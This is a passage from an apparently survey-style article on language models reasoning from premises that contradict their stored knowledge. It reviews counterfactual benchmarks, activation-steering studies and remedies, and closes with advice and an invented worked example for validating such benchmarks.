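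Zhang tested text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, on 100 QASC questions. It got 97 right when the supplied facts were true and 75 when they were false. In 20 of its 25 errors on the altered questions, it chose the answer that had been correct before the change. Picking at random among the seven wrong options would have produced three or four such answers. In all 20 cases, the model had introduced a real fact that was not in the prompt and reasoned validly from it.

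Each prompt began with four worked examples. Zhang changed these so that their reasoning also started from false facts, but this did not help. The model still got only 74 questions right and reverted to the original answer 19 times.

False facts did much less harm in a second test, which used sentences such as "Cats are afraid of mice". The model got 48 of 50 answerable questions right. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model seems to have paired the animals while ignoring which one feared the other. When told only that sheep are afraid of wolves, it answered that a wolf was afraid of sheep. A model that does this will get the answerable questions right whichever animal the sentence says is afraid, without overriding what it knows about cats and mice.

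### True facts that a model does not have

Outside tests, a conflict often arises because the world has changed since a model's training. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built TRACK, a benchmark for conflicts of this kind, with 500 questions based on Wikidata, 500 programming problems and 500 mathematics problems. A model might be asked where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born, which it will get wrong if it answers for the previous prime minister. A programming problem might require a function that has replaced an older one.

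The researchers break each problem into the facts it requires and ask the model about each fact ten times. If the correct answer is not the most common response, they count the fact as unknown to that model. They then give the model the whole problem, with and without the unknown facts supplied. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| Model | Wikidata, without facts | Wikidata, with facts | Code, without | Code, with | Math, without | Math, with |
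|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 32.6 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 40.4 | 40.2 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 17.1 | 90.9 | 24.3 | 26.3 | 58.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 26.8 | 91.6 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8 | 93.7 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 94.0 | 98.7 |

On the Wikidata questions, three of these models used the new facts very well. Llama barely improved, and since a far smaller Qwen model succeeded, the cause may be how Llama handled the prompt rather than entrenched stored knowledge. The gains on code and mathematics were small, but the models already had more of the required facts there. Feng and colleagues emphasize that supplying facts can worsen performance, but the declines in this table are all within the margin of error.

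A second score requires both a correct answer and reasoning that uses every necessary fact. This excludes answers that are right by luck, as when a model relies on a former president whose spouse happens to come from the same place as the current president's. Models can still fail when their reasoning includes every necessary fact. On the programming problems, o4-mini's reasoning included all the necessary facts in 77% of responses, but only 41% of responses both included them and produced a working program.

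TRACK provides limited evidence about conflict for two reasons. First, the models sometimes failed to use facts that they had answered correctly beforehand, and conflict can't explain those failures. Second, TRACK counts a fact as unknown whether the model has stored a contradictory answer or no answer at all. A model that names the same former prime minister ten times has stored an outdated answer, while one that gives ten different names is only guessing. Separating these cases would show whether a contradictory answer is harder to overcome than a missing one.

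### Adding more facts

Feng and colleagues also pooled the unknown facts from up to 500 questions and put them all in the prompt. The table gives the stricter score on the Wikidata questions.

| Questions whose facts are pooled | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 83.6 | 59.3 | 46.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 77.7 | 62.3 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.8 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 70.8 |

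The Qwen models got much worse, while GPT-4.1-mini did not. The added facts belong to other questions, so the model has to find a few relevant sentences among many irrelevant ones, but it does not have to override any more beliefs. The decline is therefore better evidence of distraction than of conflict with stored knowledge.

In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) put several conflicts into a single chain of reasoning. They kept the questions from MuSiQue but had a language model replace the answer to every step with an invented one and rewrite the passages to match. For the question about who succeeded the first president of Namibia, the new passages would name an invented first president and an invented successor. The researchers then added distractors, which are passages supporting similar but wrong chains, and told models to use only the supplied text. For two models, the table shows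 the percentage of answers that exactly matched the key.

| Passages supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 59.1 |
| Rewritten | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| Rewritten, with distractors | 19.3 | 47.7 |
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Rewriting the passages lowered Qwen's score more than adding distractors did. The comparison is less certain for Gemini, because Yun and colleagues elsewhere give its score on the full test as 44.3, which would make the two losses about 8 and 7 points.

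Stored knowledge may not be the cause of the drop in performance on rewritten passages. Yun and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong answers were true in the real world, the figure that made Zhang's result so informative. They also don't mention having people check the rewritten passages, so a few may not support the new answer.

Scores were lowest on the longest questions. GPT-4o's fell from 43.8 on two-step questions to 31.9 on four-step ones, and Gemini's from 44.9 to 40.7. Longer questions contain more replaced facts, but they also need more inferences and come with more distractors. Without scores on the original passages for each length, we can't tell whether each additional replaced fact lowers scores further.

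### Evidence from inside models

Tests of behavior show that plausibility affects judgments of validity, but not how. To investigate, researchers look at a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its successive layers compute as it processes text. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose that the points for arguments a model judges valid lie mostly to one side of the points for arguments it judges invalid. The difference between the two averages then gives a direction for validity:

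v<sub>validity</sub> = μ<sub>valid</sub> − μ<sub>invalid</sub>.

A concept that corresponds to a direction in this way has a linear representation. Steering means adding the difference to a model's activations or subtracting it from them while the model runs. If the model's answer changes, the direction has a causal effect on the answer.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, applied this method to ten Qwen and Gemma models. The models judged whether syllogisms were valid and, in a separate task, whether single statements were true. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, it was right about every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of those with an implausible one. For invalid arguments, it was right 68% of the time when the conclusion was plausible and 98% when it was not. The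 rate at which it accepted valid arguments was therefore about 68 points higher than the rate for invalid ones when conclusions were plausible, and 59 points higher when they were implausible. Because these gaps are similar, most of the effect was a response bias toward calling arguments with plausible conclusions valid.

Steering along the validity direction in the later layers could reverse nearly all of a model's judgments of validity. Steering along the plausibility direction, which the researchers derived only from judgments about single statements, also reversed many validity judgments in some layers. Steering along the validity direction likewise changed judgments about what was true.

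The directions for validity and plausibility were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between about 0.5 and 0.64 in the two models studied most closely. The similarity between validity and two other concepts, such as whether a request is harmless, was between −0.17 and 0.13. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be larger when the validity and plausibility directions were more similar. This result is only a correlation, whereas the steering experiments show a causal effect.

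The steering experiments show that pushing activations along the plausibility direction can change a model's verdict, but not that the same shift occurs when a model reads an implausible argument and makes an ordinary error. The researchers also measured activations just before the models answered. Since "valid" and "true" are both words of approval, some of the similarity could come from preparing similar answers. The comparison with harmlessness makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

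Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that having models write out their reasoning greatly reduced the content effect but did not significantly change the similarity between the two directions. Their account does not explain this result, so something else must determine how much the similarity affects the models' answers.

They then tried to separate the two concepts by steering the model with the difference between the average activations in the two tasks. They measured the content effect on a scale from 0, where plausibility has no effect, to 1, where it determines every verdict. Steering lowered Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.35 to 0.07, but its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many errors as before, though they favored plausible conclusions much less.

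In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared activations that led to correct answers with those that led to biased ones, and steered models toward the activations that led to correct answers. A fixed adjustment did not work for every model. Choosing the adjustment separately for each argument worked better, raising accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. The method is useful for reducing bias, but because it steers toward correct answers, it reveals less about why models give wrong ones.

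In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) looked for a circuit, meaning a group of model components that together carry out the inference. They found one in GPT-2 by altering its activations and observing the effect on its output. Given that all A are B and all B are C, the model has to complete "all A are" with C. The circuit suppresses B, the term the premises share, which leaves C as the answer. It works on arguments made of letters, so it does not depend on knowledge of the subject. With real words, other components that carry common knowledge also influence the output. This is consistent with a model having some ability to reason from form alone, and stored knowledge interfering with the result. However, GPT-2 is a very small model from 2019, and the circuit handled only the kinds of syllogism that models were already fairly good at.

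### Asking about the facts first

If models fail because they cannot set a belief aside, having them state the belief separately might help. Joishy and colleagues tested this with a method they call Flag and Reason. The model first says whether the conclusion is factually correct, answering only yes or no. In the next turn of the same conversation, it receives the whole argument and judges whether the conclusion follows.

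The average accuracy gap between knowledge-aligned and knowledge-conflicting arguments fell from 14 percentage points to 7, and overall accuracy rose by 4 points. The improvement was largest on Hierarchical Syllogisms, where GPT-4o's accuracy on conflicting arguments rose from 76% to nearly 100%. Putting both requests in a single prompt eliminated the benefit.

On LogicBench, the average accuracy gap between aligned and conflicting arguments shrank from 18 points to less than one, partly because accuracy on the easier, aligned arguments fell by about 4 points. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63% to 43% on aligned arguments and rose from 58% to 88% on conflicting ones, so it seems to have overcorrected. Its overall accuracy on Hierarchical Syllogisms also fell, from 96% to 84%.

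Joishy and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that models had trouble suppressing their beliefs. But asking about truth and validity in separate turns also makes it clearer that they are different questions, which would help a model that had misunderstood the task. The single prompt also mentioned both questions and failed, which counts somewhat against this second explanation. A useful control would first ask whether some unrelated statement is true. If that worked equally well, the benefit could not come from addressing the belief that conflicts with the argument.

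### Restating the rules as code

Another possible remedy is to change how the rules look. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the rules are blocks of words that the player can push around. "Wall is stop" makes walls solid. Replacing "stop" with "you" lets the player control the walls.

The researchers gave models 45 situations with unusual rules, described either in ordinary English or as assignments in code. They measured the probability of the move the rules called for minus the probability of the move ordinary expectations suggested, so a positive number means the model correctly favored the move that followed the rules.

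| Model | Rules in English | Rules in code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3 8B | −0.16 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.18 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Larger models in each family favored the usual answer more than smaller ones did when the problem was in English, as they had with the redefined π, but they did better when it was in code. Xu and colleagues conclude that ordinary language activates old associations and that code suppresses them.

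The table does not fully support such a general conclusion. Code made the smallest Qwen model much worse and the middle one little different. The code also kept words such as "wall", so it did not remove all the associations. It may have helped the larger models mainly by stating more exactly how the rules determine the next position.

Results from playing the game support the same conclusion. When Gemini 3 Pro chose moves directly, it solved 62% of levels with familiar rules and 13% of those with unusual ones. When it wrote a program to find a solution, it solved 71% and 31%, which still left a gap of 40 points. People who had watched a tutorial solved 96% and 82%, so the unusual levels were somewhat harder for them too.

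Xu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to turn a level's rules into a program, which a separate search procedure then used to find a solution. One version learned from pairs of identical maps with contradictory rules, so it could not predict the right program from the objects alone. It solved 34 of 45 levels with unusual rules, compared with 27 for a version trained in the ordinary way. With familiar rules, it solved 42 levels and the ordinary version solved 40. The paired training helped most where expectations were misleading, as would be expected if the model had learned to pay more attention to the rules, although a difference of seven levels is small.

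### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning step by step clearly reduces the content effect on syllogisms. When Bertolazzi and colleagues had models do this before answering, the effect fell from 0.35 to 0.10 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.21 to 0.01 for Qwen3-14B. A syllogism has only two premises, and writing them down helps the model keep track of both.

The results are less consistent on longer problems. With the missing facts supplied, Qwen-3 4B answered 94% of TRACK's Wikidata questions correctly in its ordinary mode but only 63% when it reasoned at length. Qwen-3 1.7B fell from 91% to 51%. Longer reasoning made little difference for Qwen-3 8B, and o4-mini, which reasons at length, did no better than GPT-4.1-mini. But on mathematics, longer reasoning raised Qwen-3 1.7B's score from 58% to 76%. These scores don't show whether the small models went back to outdated facts or went wrong for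 some other reason.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models fall back on familiar problems. It changed the conditions of well-known puzzles and mathematics problems, and reasoning models often overrode the change and solved the familiar version. Sometimes a model's reasoning dismissed the new condition as a mistake in the question. Further reasoning steps can help a model catch a premise it has ignored, but they can also lead it to reject a premise stated in the question.

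Longer reasoning does not guarantee success. In *Baba Is You*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote almost three times as much reasoning for levels with unusual rules as for levels with familiar ones, but it solved only 13% of the unusual levels, compared with 58% of the familiar ones.

### Belief, wording or doubt

At least three things could explain why models err on questions that conflict with their stored knowledge. A model may fail to set that knowledge aside, it may have trouble with unfamiliar wording, or the question may not make clear whether it is about the real world or a hypothetical one.

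When a model's wrong answer matches the real world, the best explanation is that the model failed to suppress its stored knowledge. Such errors include the 20 reversions in Zhang's test and nearly three-quarters of o1-preview's errors on KOR-Bench's counterfactual questions. Both tests offered the real-world answer as an option, which made it easy to choose. When models had to write their own answers in MemoReason, they rarely reproduced the original ones, so failed suppression does not explain every error.

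Unfamiliar wording probably accounts for some of the remaining errors. A rewritten passage contains combinations of words that a model has seldom seen, and it may process them less reliably even when they don't contradict anything it has learned. But unfamiliarity does not seem to be the main problem, because models did better on arguments made of random letters, which should be the least familiar, than on arguments that contradicted their knowledge. In another experiment, Joishy and colleagues left the arguments unchanged and added evidence, written by a language model, for or against their premises and conclusions. They warned the models that the evidence might be made up, and it had no bearing on validity. Models still judged valid arguments more accurately when the evidence supported the conclusion and less accurately when it contradicted it, a difference that odd wording in the arguments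 cannot explain.

Models may also err because they misunderstand whether a question is about the premises or the real world, and this explanation is harder to rule out. CounterLogic's questions, read on their own, seem to be about the real world. Children and unschooled adults reasoned better when experimenters made clear that the premises belonged to another world. However, CounterLogic explicitly instructed its models to rely on the premises, and Zhang's model had four worked examples that did so. The models in both studies still erred toward real-world knowledge. Misunderstanding may contribute, but a clear instruction does not remove the problem. Testing the same questions with different instructions, from none to an explicit fictional setting, would show how much misunderstanding contributes.

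A model is often right to distrust a false premise. If someone pastes in a web page that gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, an assistant should object instead of calculating how many tablets to take. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a model that excels on their benchmark could be easier to mislead with malicious instructions or misinformation. TRACK avoids this problem because the facts it supplies are true. In CRiT-QA, by contrast, a model that correctly names Namibia's real second president gets no credit, which is fair only because the model is instructed to answer from the passages.

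## Checking that a benchmark isolates reasoning

A model can do well on invented material because the answer options reveal the correct answer, or badly because the invented passages contradict themselves. Neither result would be evidence about the model's reasoning. Evaluators can use six tests to check for these and other explanations of a score.

| Other explanation for the score | Test |
|---|---|
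| Models can answer without the premises | Withhold the premises and see whether accuracy falls to chance |
| The model never held the belief that the item contradicts | Ask about the belief separately |
| An invented name is real, or a changed passage contradicts itself | Search for the names and check the passage |
| One version is harder than the other | Keep everything the same except the names or facts |
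| The wording is unclear or the answer key is wrong | Have people or a program work out the answers, and test people on both versions |
| The model saw the items in training | Generate new versions after release |

### Withholding the premises

If a question depends on its premises, a model that isn't given them should do no better than guessing. Guessing scores about 25% on questions with four options, 50% on yes-or-no questions, and close to zero when the model has to write its own answer. The SynthWorlds questions about invented people pass this test, with a closed-book score of 0.2, and KOR-Bench's operator questions come fairly close.

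Multiple-choice questions can fail badly at isolating reasoning. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) created an exam about the Glianorex, a fictional gland. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The exam had 488 questions in English, which the models also translated into French.

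Fourteen models averaged 63.8% on the questions without seeing either textbook, although none of them could have known anything about the gland. Two physicians each scored 27% on 100 of the English questions and said they had resorted to guessing. Guessing on 100 such questions usually produces a score between 17% and 33%, so the physicians did about as well as chance.

To find out where the models' extra marks came from, Griot and colleagues also removed the questions. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% with the questions and options, and 46.5% with the options alone. The options alone therefore raised its score about 21 points above guessing, and the questions added another 24.

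One of the French questions shows how the options can help a test-taker guess the answer. Each option names a diagnostic method, a hormone and a treatment. Two options share a method and recommend drugs that act on the production of a hormone, while the other two each have a method and treatment that no other option has. People who write wrong options often start with the right one and change a detail, so the right answer is likely to be among options that resemble each other. Here it is one of the two similar options, so a test-taker who noticed the resemblance and guessed between them would have a 50% chance of being right.

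Questions can also contain clues. One asks how to treat an invented disease in a man who works night shifts, drinks, gets little exercise and eats mostly processed food. One of the options includes a dietary supplement, an exercise plan, giving up alcohol, adjusting his body clock and managing stress. This option addresses nearly everything in the description, so a reader who has never heard of the disease would probably prefer it to surgery or a "Neurexin transplantation".

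DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning mentioned similar strategies. One response included the claim that very specific answers are often correct when the others are generic. The reasoning also relied on the assumption that invented autoimmune diseases resemble real ones, and sometimes included made-up facts about the gland, which usually led to wrong answers. The model does not seem to have simply picked the longest option, since the options it chose did not differ significantly in length from the others.

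Language models wrote the questions, so the models taking the exam might have recognized familiar habits of writing. GPT-4 Turbo had no advantage on its own English questions, scoring 65% on those and 69% on Claude's, but this does not rule out habits that all such models share. Designers therefore can't assume that models will fail to guess an answer just because people do.

Real benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer options from three widely used tests. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model did significantly better than if it had always chosen the letter that was most often correct. Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote that test's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

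Models sometimes use real inference to do well without the question, but this is not the ability the test was supposed to measure. Balepur and colleagues also had models guess the missing question and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which Llama 2 picked the right answer and had guessed a question that one of the options answered. In 42% of them, the guessed question meant the same as the original.

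Removing the answer options would solve the problem, but written answers are harder to score. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) includes prompts in which the model must select every correct statement from a list. This makes lucky guesses less likely, since five statements allow 31 different selections, but the wording of a statement can still reveal whether it is correct.

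A more reliable remedy is to write four sets of premises for the same question and options, so that each option is correct for one set. A model that ignores the premises will then average 25% accuracy, whatever clues the options contain. Balepur and colleagues recommend a similar format, in which items come in pairs that differ slightly in wording but have different answers.

### Confirming that the model holds the belief

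A false premise tests whether a model can set a belief aside only if the model believes the premise is false. Suppose contradicting a belief lowers accuracy by 10 points. False premises will then lower the overall accuracy of a model that knows 90% of the facts in a benchmark by 9 points, and that of a model that knows 40% by 4 points, although both are equally easy to mislead. Less knowledgeable models can therefore look more robust than they are.

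Tighidet and colleagues assumed that models had been trained on text about MemoReason's famous subjects, but they did not test each model's knowledge of them. Their count of how often names appeared in one OLMo model's training data is only a rough guide to what that model had learned.

A more direct test is to ask the model about each fact several times without the passage, as Feng and colleagues did for TRACK. An evaluator can then compare the gap on facts the model reliably gets right with the gap on the other facts. If the two gaps are equally large, stored knowledge is probably not the cause. Because the facts in each group differ from model to model, comparing models still requires scores on the full set of items.

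### Checking invented names and passages

MemoReason searched Wikipedia and the web for every invented name. It also instructed the model that proposed the names to avoid endings such as "-ford" and "-bridge", which tend to produce real surnames and towns. A name can also clash with the text, so the instructions ruled out militaristic names for relief organizations.

A passage with new names can still contradict itself. *CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of multi-step questions about altered Wikipedia passages, includes an example based on Radio City, an Indian radio station. The real station started in Bengaluru in 2001 and reached other cities later. In the altered passage, the station launched in 2002, but it did not reach the city where it "first launched" until 2008, two years after it reached another city. A question about where the station began would have no consistent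 answer, and an evaluator might mistake the resulting errors for poor reasoning.

The Glianorex textbooks also contain contradictions, including slightly different locations for the gland. These did no harm in the experiment because the models never saw the textbooks. But if an evaluator gave the models a textbook, different chapters might support different answer options. MemoReason's written rules prevent many such problems, but only those that someone anticipated.

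### Matching the difficulty of two versions

Wu, Yang and colleagues built the CofCA benchmark by replacing the names and key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translating the passages into Chinese and back to vary the wording. A language model wrote three questions about each passage, one that took two steps to answer, one that took three and one that took four. For comparison, the researchers drew 300 questions from each of three existing benchmarks about real facts: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. GPT-4's answers exactly matched the key for 69.9% of the HotpotQA questions but only 53.1% of the two-step questions about altered passages. The researchers concluded that memory probably inflates scores on the benchmarks about real facts.

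Tighidet and colleagues object that the real and altered sets use different passages and questions, so a difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap. CofCA's own results support this objection. On real facts, GPT-4 scored 69.9% on HotpotQA, 59.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 57.3% on MuSiQue, a range of 12.6 points. Its score on the two-step altered questions is 16.8 points below its HotpotQA score but only 4.2 points below its MuSiQue score. MuSiQue isn't a fair match either, since some of its questions take four steps.

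Wu, Yang and colleagues also made a closer comparison, which Tighidet and colleagues do not discuss. They altered another 300 passages, this time from HotpotQA itself, and used only two-step questions. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for two of the six models.

| Passages | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.35 | 78.35 |
| Names and phrases replaced | 65.62 | 71.55 |
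| Replaced and reworded | 63.49 | 68.18 |

GPT-4's gap is now 7.9 points, less than half its earlier size. The questions about the altered passages were still new, so they may have been harder than the originals. Rewording alone lowered GPT-4's score by about two points. Both altered versions describe invented people, so a lack of stored facts can't explain those two points. The objection is therefore right about the main comparison, and the closer comparison is consistent with a smaller effect of uncertain size.

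MemoReason avoids this problem by using the same questions and sentence structure in both versions. Designers should still check that the new names aren't much longer and that the new numbers aren't harder to add or subtract.

### Verifying the answers

Two experts reviewed a sample of 300 CofCA questions and agreed with each other 94% of the time. GPT-4 also judged whether each answer followed from its passage, and found that 92% to 94% did. If the other 6% to 8% of questions really can't be answered from their passages, and the real benchmarks have fewer such flaws, these questions could account for several points of the gap.

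CofCA's exact matching is also too strict. It marked GPT-4's answer "4 August 2002" wrong because the answer key had "2002". When GPT-4 Turbo instead judged whether answers meant the same thing, GPT-4's scores rose to 74.8% on HotpotQA and 57.6% on the two-step altered questions. The gap was still about 17 points, so strict matching does not explain it.

At least two people reviewed every MemoReason template. A later audit found 15 flawed questions, about 1.4% of the total, and the team corrected them. Some mistakes in a template affect both versions equally and leave the gap between their scores unchanged. But a mistake in the formula that computes new answers affects only the fictitious versions, so reviewers need to work out some of those answers themselves.

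MemoReason's automatic judge agreed with a human on all 200 answers in a test sample. Tighidet and colleagues calculate from this that the judge accepts at least 98.2% of right answers and rejects at least 98.2% of wrong ones. But they use all 200 answers for both limits, although each answer is either right or wrong. If half were right and half were wrong, each limit would be about 96.4%. The lower limit matters because MemoReason's overall gaps range from 1.3 to 5.3 points, so a judge slightly stricter about unfamiliar names could create part of a gap.

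For formal questions, a program can check that the answer follows from the premises. It can also remove one premise at a time and check that the answer no longer follows. If the answer still follows, a model can skip a step and get the question right.

People should also answer both versions with the text in front of them. Neither the Glianorex study nor MemoReason includes such a test. If people who know little about the subject do equally well on both versions, the two are probably about equally hard. People who know the subject may do better on the real version because, like models, they can draw on prior knowledge, so evaluators should ask participants what they already know. Participants' comments can also reveal ambiguities that lead to disputed answer keys. A comprehension check can show whether a model understood the changed condition.

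### Making new versions after release

Published questions can end up in training data. Evaluators can then generate new questions from the same templates, with different names and numbers. If a model does better on the published questions than on the new ones, it has probably seen the published ones. Each row of the MemoReason dataset contains a canary, a distinctive marker that helps developers find the data and leave it out of training. The canary works only if developers choose to exclude the data.

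New names do not hide the template. A model trained on the published questions could learn, for example, that a certain passage always comes with a question about the time between two events. Keeping some templates private would help prevent this. Names also become familiar once they are published, so designers should not reuse them.

Balepur and colleagues tested for memorization by giving models questions with four copies of the right answer, four blank options, or no options. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could consistently beat chance. The models barely beat chance in one case and did not beat it in the others. However, the test would not detect a model that remembered the wording of an answer but not its letter.

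### Gaps and error ratios

The difference between two versions can look large or small depending on how evaluators calculate it. The absolute gap is simply one accuracy minus the other. Tighidet and colleagues also report an error ratio,

(1 − Acc<sub>fict</sub>) / (1 − Acc<sub>fact</sub>),

where Acc<sub>fact</sub> is the accuracy on the original documents and Acc<sub>fict</sub> the accuracy on the fictitious ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a gap of 3.37 points. Its error rate rose from 4.33% to 7.70%, which gives a ratio of 1.78.

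| Model | Original (%) | Fictitious (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 3.37 | 1.78 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 5.31 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25 | 76.88 | 1.37 | 1.06 |

OLMo has the largest gap, but Claude has the largest ratio. The gap shows how many more answers will be wrong. The ratio is more informative for someone who relies on a model because it rarely makes mistakes, but it can mislead at either extreme. If accuracy falls from 99.5% to 98.5%, the ratio is 3, but on 1,200 questions the original error rate is based on only six mistakes. A model that gets half of the original questions right can't have a ratio above 2, even if it gets every fictitious question wrong.

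Neither measure shows changes that cancel out, either. In about 5.3% of comparisons, Claude answered the original version correctly and the fictitious version incorrectly. In about 1.9%, the reverse was true. The gap is the difference between these two figures.

A small gap may only mean that the questions were too hard or too easy. Suppose a model can work out 20% of the real questions and 10% of the fictitious ones, and guesses among four options on the rest. It will score 40% and 32.5%, so guessing shrinks the gap from 10 points to 7.5. If it can't work out any of the questions, it will score about 25% on both sets, however much it depends on familiar names. Easy questions also shrink the gap. If the model always gets the easiest 80% right, and its accuracy on the rest falls from 90% on the real questions to 70% on the fictitious ones, the overall gap is only 4 points.

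Combining different kinds of question can have a similar effect. Claude's gap was 7.8 points on MemoReason's reasoning questions with changed answers, but only 3.37 overall because the gap was smaller on the other questions. Reporting only the largest drop can overstate the effect. The paper's abstract mentions drops of "up to 15.7%", but that figure comes from one model on one type of question and has a confidence interval from 6.5 to 24.8 points. When the task is to judge validity, evaluators should also report results for valid and invalid arguments separately, so that readers can detect response bias.

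### Many questions from few documents

MemoReason's 12,000 fictitious questions come from only 100 documents. If a document contains a confusing sentence, a model may get the same question wrong in all ten versions. Those ten errors have a single cause, so counting them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

GPT-OSS-20B got 87.65% of the fictitious questions right. If its answers were independent, the margin of error would be

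1.96 × √(0.8765 × 0.1235 / 12,000),

or about 0.6 points. The interval that Tighidet and colleagues report runs from 86.15% to 89.08%, a margin of about 1.5 points. In terms of precision, the 12,000 questions are worth only about 1,900 independent ones.

The researchers calculated the wider interval by resampling whole documents. They drew 100 documents at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They kept every question and version for each document drawn, so a confusing document entered or left the sample with all the errors it caused. They then recalculated the gap. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results formed the confidence interval. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.10 points, with an interval from 1.44 to 4.77.

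Adding more versions of the same documents would narrow this interval only a little, while adding new documents would narrow it much more. Resampling can't correct a flaw that affects every document, such as a judge that is too strict about invented names.

### Validating one item

Suppose a designer wants to test whether models can follow a rule that contradicts a familiar one. The item and all the results here are invented. The first draft reads:

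> At the drawbridge in Marlow, drivers cross when the light is red and stop when it is green. The light is red when the bridge is down and green when it is up. The bridge is down. Should drivers cross or stop?

The correct answer is "cross", but models still give it 98% of the time when the designer removes the first two sentences, because drivers normally cross a drawbridge when it is down. The designer therefore makes the light red on odd-numbered dates and green on even-numbered ones.

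The designer then asks each model ten times what red and green traffic lights mean. Every model consistently answers that red means stop, so the rule does contradict the models' world knowledge. The designer also searches the web for Marlow, finds that it is an English town with a well-known bridge, and changes the name to Trennovar, which returns no results.

Swapping "red" and "green" in the first sentence gives the lights their usual meanings without changing the problem's length or the steps needed to solve it. Pairing each rule with an odd date and an even date gives four versions.

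| Rule | Date | Light | Correct answer | Answer from the usual meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red means cross | 17th | Red | Cross | Stop |
| Red means cross | 18th | Green | Stop | Cross |
| Green means cross | 17th | Red | Stop | Stop |
| Green means cross | 18th | Green | Cross | Cross |

A model that doesn't see the first sentence can't average more than 50%, because the correct answer for each date changes with the rule. A model that reads everything but always gives the lights their usual meanings also scores 50%, so the designer reports scores for the two rules separately.

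A program confirms that each version has exactly one answer and that no answer follows if any of the three statements is missing. A reviewer objects to the word "should", because a careful driver might stop at a red light whatever the local rule is. The designer rewrites the question to ask what the rules require. Forty people then answer one version each. With the usual meanings, 19 out of 20 are right, and with the unusual ones, 18 out of 20. The wording is therefore clear enough, though 40 people are too few to detect a small difference in difficulty. The accepted version reads:

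> On the one-lane bridge at Trennovar, drivers cross when the light is red and stop when it is green. The light is red all day on odd-numbered dates and green all day on even-numbered dates. Today is the 17th. According to these rules, do drivers cross or stop today?

After the benchmark's release, a program can change the item's town, its date and which dates have a red light. It has to keep the colors, because the item contradicts a belief about red and green. The designer treats all versions of the item as one unit when calculating confidence intervals.
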